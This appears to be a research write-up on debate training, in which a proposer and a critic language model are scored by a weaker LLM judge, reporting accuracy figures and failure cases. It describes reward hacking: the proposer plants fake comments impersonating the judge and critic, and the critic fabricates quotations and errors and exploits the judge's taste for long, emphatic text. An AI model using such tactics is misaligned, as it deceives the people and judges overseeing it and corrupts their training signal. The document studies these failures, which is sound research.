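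One published example casts doubt on what the strongest critiques contributed. A programming problem asked how long a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) because it gave the right answer for the one sample. A weak critique tried several small cases and reported that the formula worked in all of them, though it was wrong about one. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique claimed that the right answer for two arms of length 1 was 4, while the formula gave 6, and the judge lowered the score to 0.

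The group describes this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail for that input, but the right answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first end, one to return to the middle, and three more on average to reach the other end. The critique led the judge to the right verdict with a wrong calculation. The judge answers in a single word, so it had no chance to work out the number.

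Best-of-N also can't reveal everything that training would, because it chooses among texts for one question at a time and the debater never learns habits that carry over to other questions. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation, since training may favour tricks that work on the judge whatever the question. The group also cautions that it tested few questions, though 30 more chosen at random gave similar overall results.

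### Training a proposer and a critic together

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported results from full training runs on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solves about 66% of these problems itself. The larger model began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared three sources of reward: the judge's verdict on Alice's solution alone, the judge's verdict after Bob's critique, and a direct check against the answer key.

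| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

The score with the answer key, 77.30, is roughly what the model could reach with a perfect judge. Training without a critic gives 72.63, which is 4.67 points lower. Adding a critic raises the score to 74.74, a gain of 2.11 points, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap.

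This percentage is uncertain because it divides one small difference by another, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. If the true value of that figure were one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it were one point lower, 57%. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really was higher than the peak without a critic, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

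The researchers consider what happened after the peak more important. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her solutions became less accurate, and MCC, which measures how well verdicts track correctness, declined steadily. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The researchers needed the answer key to find each peak. Someone training a model on questions without known answers couldn't tell when to stop, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than the two-point difference suggests.

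When Alice had no opponent, she exploited the judge by inserting comments in her solutions that impersonated Bob or the judge and approved of her work. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Instructing the judge to ignore persuasive language didn't prevent any of this.

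In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. At lunch, a colleague knows only that letter 8 has already been typed. The task is to count the possible orders in which the remaining letters could be typed. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon, so that the order depends only on which of the first seven letters remain, and answered 2⁷ = 128. She then invented notes that described Bob as unable to find flaws and the judge as finding the logic clean. The real judge accepted her answer.

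But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing these over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. An opponent can point out in one sentence that letter 9 could arrive later.

Some of debate's stability may have come from slower training. When training both players, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice may therefore have had less opportunity to discover tricks by the end of a debate run than she had early in a run without a critic. The researchers don't describe a run without a critic at the lower rate. Slower training doesn't obviously explain debate's higher peak, though a lower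 learning rate can sometimes help with that too.

Other attempts to protect the judge failed. When the judge had to choose between two solutions, the model exploited it even faster than before. Asking Alice to write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and eventually led to worse exploitation.

In preliminary debates, training against a critic that did not learn was no better than training without a critic. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary prompted critic was enough. The models and tasks differed, but the likelier explanation is that with best-of-N, the proposer never has time to learn to beat a fixed critic.

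### What the word limit cost

In preliminary experiments with no limit on critique length, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. A critic that always wins also prevents the proposer, Alice, from learning. If the judge rejects every solution she writes for a problem, they all get rewards near zero, so training can't teach her to favour the correct ones.

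Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. Khan and colleagues had discarded speeches that were too long, but Bob had to learn to stay within his limit. Kenton and colleagues stated the limit in his prompt and reduced his reward more the further he exceeded it. Alice's rebuttals were also limited, but her first solution was not. All three limits gave similar accuracy, so having a limit mattered more than its exact length. At 150 words, Bob sometimes dominated again and used more bold type and emphatic language, but Alice's accuracy held steady.

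A short critique is enough to refute an answer that depends on one wrong step. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest value of a product and got about 15.86. She had assumed that a certain sum could reach the lower bound set by a necessary condition. Bob wrote that no real values of x, y and z could produce that sum. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed with Bob and rejected her answer. Bob didn't have to find the true minimum, which is about 15.97.

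At about the same point in training, Bob used similar wording to attack a correct solution. Alice had treated one case separately because a formula might not apply there, and he called this contradictory. In both critiques, he accuses her of a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from his original instructions. The judge rejected the false objection after checking the algebra. Because the critiques are so short and similar in tone, the judge has to rely mostly on its own checking.

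The limit prevents Bob from explaining an error that takes several steps to see. The researchers acknowledge this drawback and want less restrictive ways to balance the game. They also think that without some restriction on the players, a critic that exploits the judge is probably the normal result of debate training with current models. The late reversals described earlier appeared in a different team's training runs, which suggests the problem isn't specific to Gemini.

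A word limit also controls only for length. Once Bob could no longer win by writing more, he looked for skipped steps in Alice's reasoning, which was useful, and for ambiguities in the problem, such as whether its numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won him part of the vote but rarely a majority.

### When the judge is weaker

Kenton and colleagues tested rebuttals with a weakened judge that could rarely solve the problems itself and had to rely on what the players wrote. Without a critic, Alice took less time to exploit this judge than the standard one, using lines such as "The judge is convinced."

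Bob exploited it as well, and the judge was easily swayed. He routinely made up direct quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. When he had a valid objection, it was nearly always that Alice had copied something incorrectly.

The judge was given both the problem and Alice's solution, so a program like the one Khan and colleagues used could have caught any invented quotation from either text. The researchers didn't use one. Adding a checker would probably have stopped this tactic, but training might then have taught Bob to give misleading explanations of accurate quotations, which string matching can't detect.

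The extra rebuttal brought Alice's accuracy close to its level with the standard judge and a single critique. MCC started lower than in that setup but fell at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that the final solutions may depend more on how quickly the judge deteriorates than on how good it is at first.

In one of these debates, Alice had correctly solved a problem about two numbers satisfying xʸ = yˣ. Bob couldn't name an error and asked the judge to look closely at her calculus. Alice replied that the derivative was standard and explained what she had used it for, and the judge accepted her answer. A judge that can't do the calculus itself may need a reply like this to learn that a vague warning is baseless. But Alice could also use the emphatic type and accusations in her rebuttals to defend a wrong solution.

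### Better solutions without more honest critics

Across these experiments, the proposer's solutions improved more reliably than the honesty of the critiques. Bob confirmed correct solutions less and less often as training went on with the standard judge, and he made up evidence with the weaker one. The model was able to recognise correct solutions, since Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him only for doing so in a separate test. But in debate, his reward depended on Alice losing votes, so he learned to reduce her votes instead.

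One response is that this doesn't matter, because a developer who uses debate for training wants the solver and can leave the critic out of the finished product. Solutions can improve even if verdicts don't become more accurate. As Arcadia Alignment points out, the judge's signal only has to be informative on average, so that correct solutions still receive more reward than wrong ones.

The strongest support for this view comes from runs in which Kenton and colleagues instructed the players to be dishonest. They told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, and at first she did, once writing in view of the judge that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training soon overrode the instruction, and her solutions became as accurate as in ordinary runs. They also told Bob to mislead the judge whether Alice's solution was right or wrong. With the weaker judge, he invented arithmetic errors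 throughout training and the judge often accepted them, so its verdicts got worse. Alice's peak accuracy was still about the same as with an ordinary critic.

These results make it hard to argue that a proposer can improve only if the critic is honest. On problems like these, it seems to have been easier for Alice to win by solving the problem correctly than by defending a wrong answer. That may not hold on harder tasks, or on tasks where a wrong answer is easier to write convincingly than a right one. The researchers expect judges to have more trouble resisting persuasive or flattering arguments when a question has no definite answer.

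The opposing view is that dishonest critiques weaken the signal over time. If false objections cut the acceptance rate of correct solutions from 50% to 25% while the rate for wrong ones stays at 20%, a correct solution's advantage in reward shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05. If the two rates meet, training no longer favours correct solutions. An experimenter with an answer key can see this happening, but without one, a fall in Alice's reward could equally mean that Bob has become better at finding real errors.

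Honest critiques also matter more when someone reads the debate to decide whether to trust a particular solution. That person needs to know whether the objection is true, and knowing that the solver improved during training helps little. Better final answers don't guarantee sound reasoning either, because a solution counts as correct in the accuracy figures even if Alice reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

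Removing the critic from the finished product may be harder than it sounds, because Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts. Every update that makes Bob better at bluffing also changes the model that writes Alice's solutions. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that learned to exploit their rewards became misaligned in other ways, though they didn't test whether Bob's habits spread to other tasks. Training Alice and Bob as separate models would keep Bob's habits out of Alice's weights but would require twice the memory.
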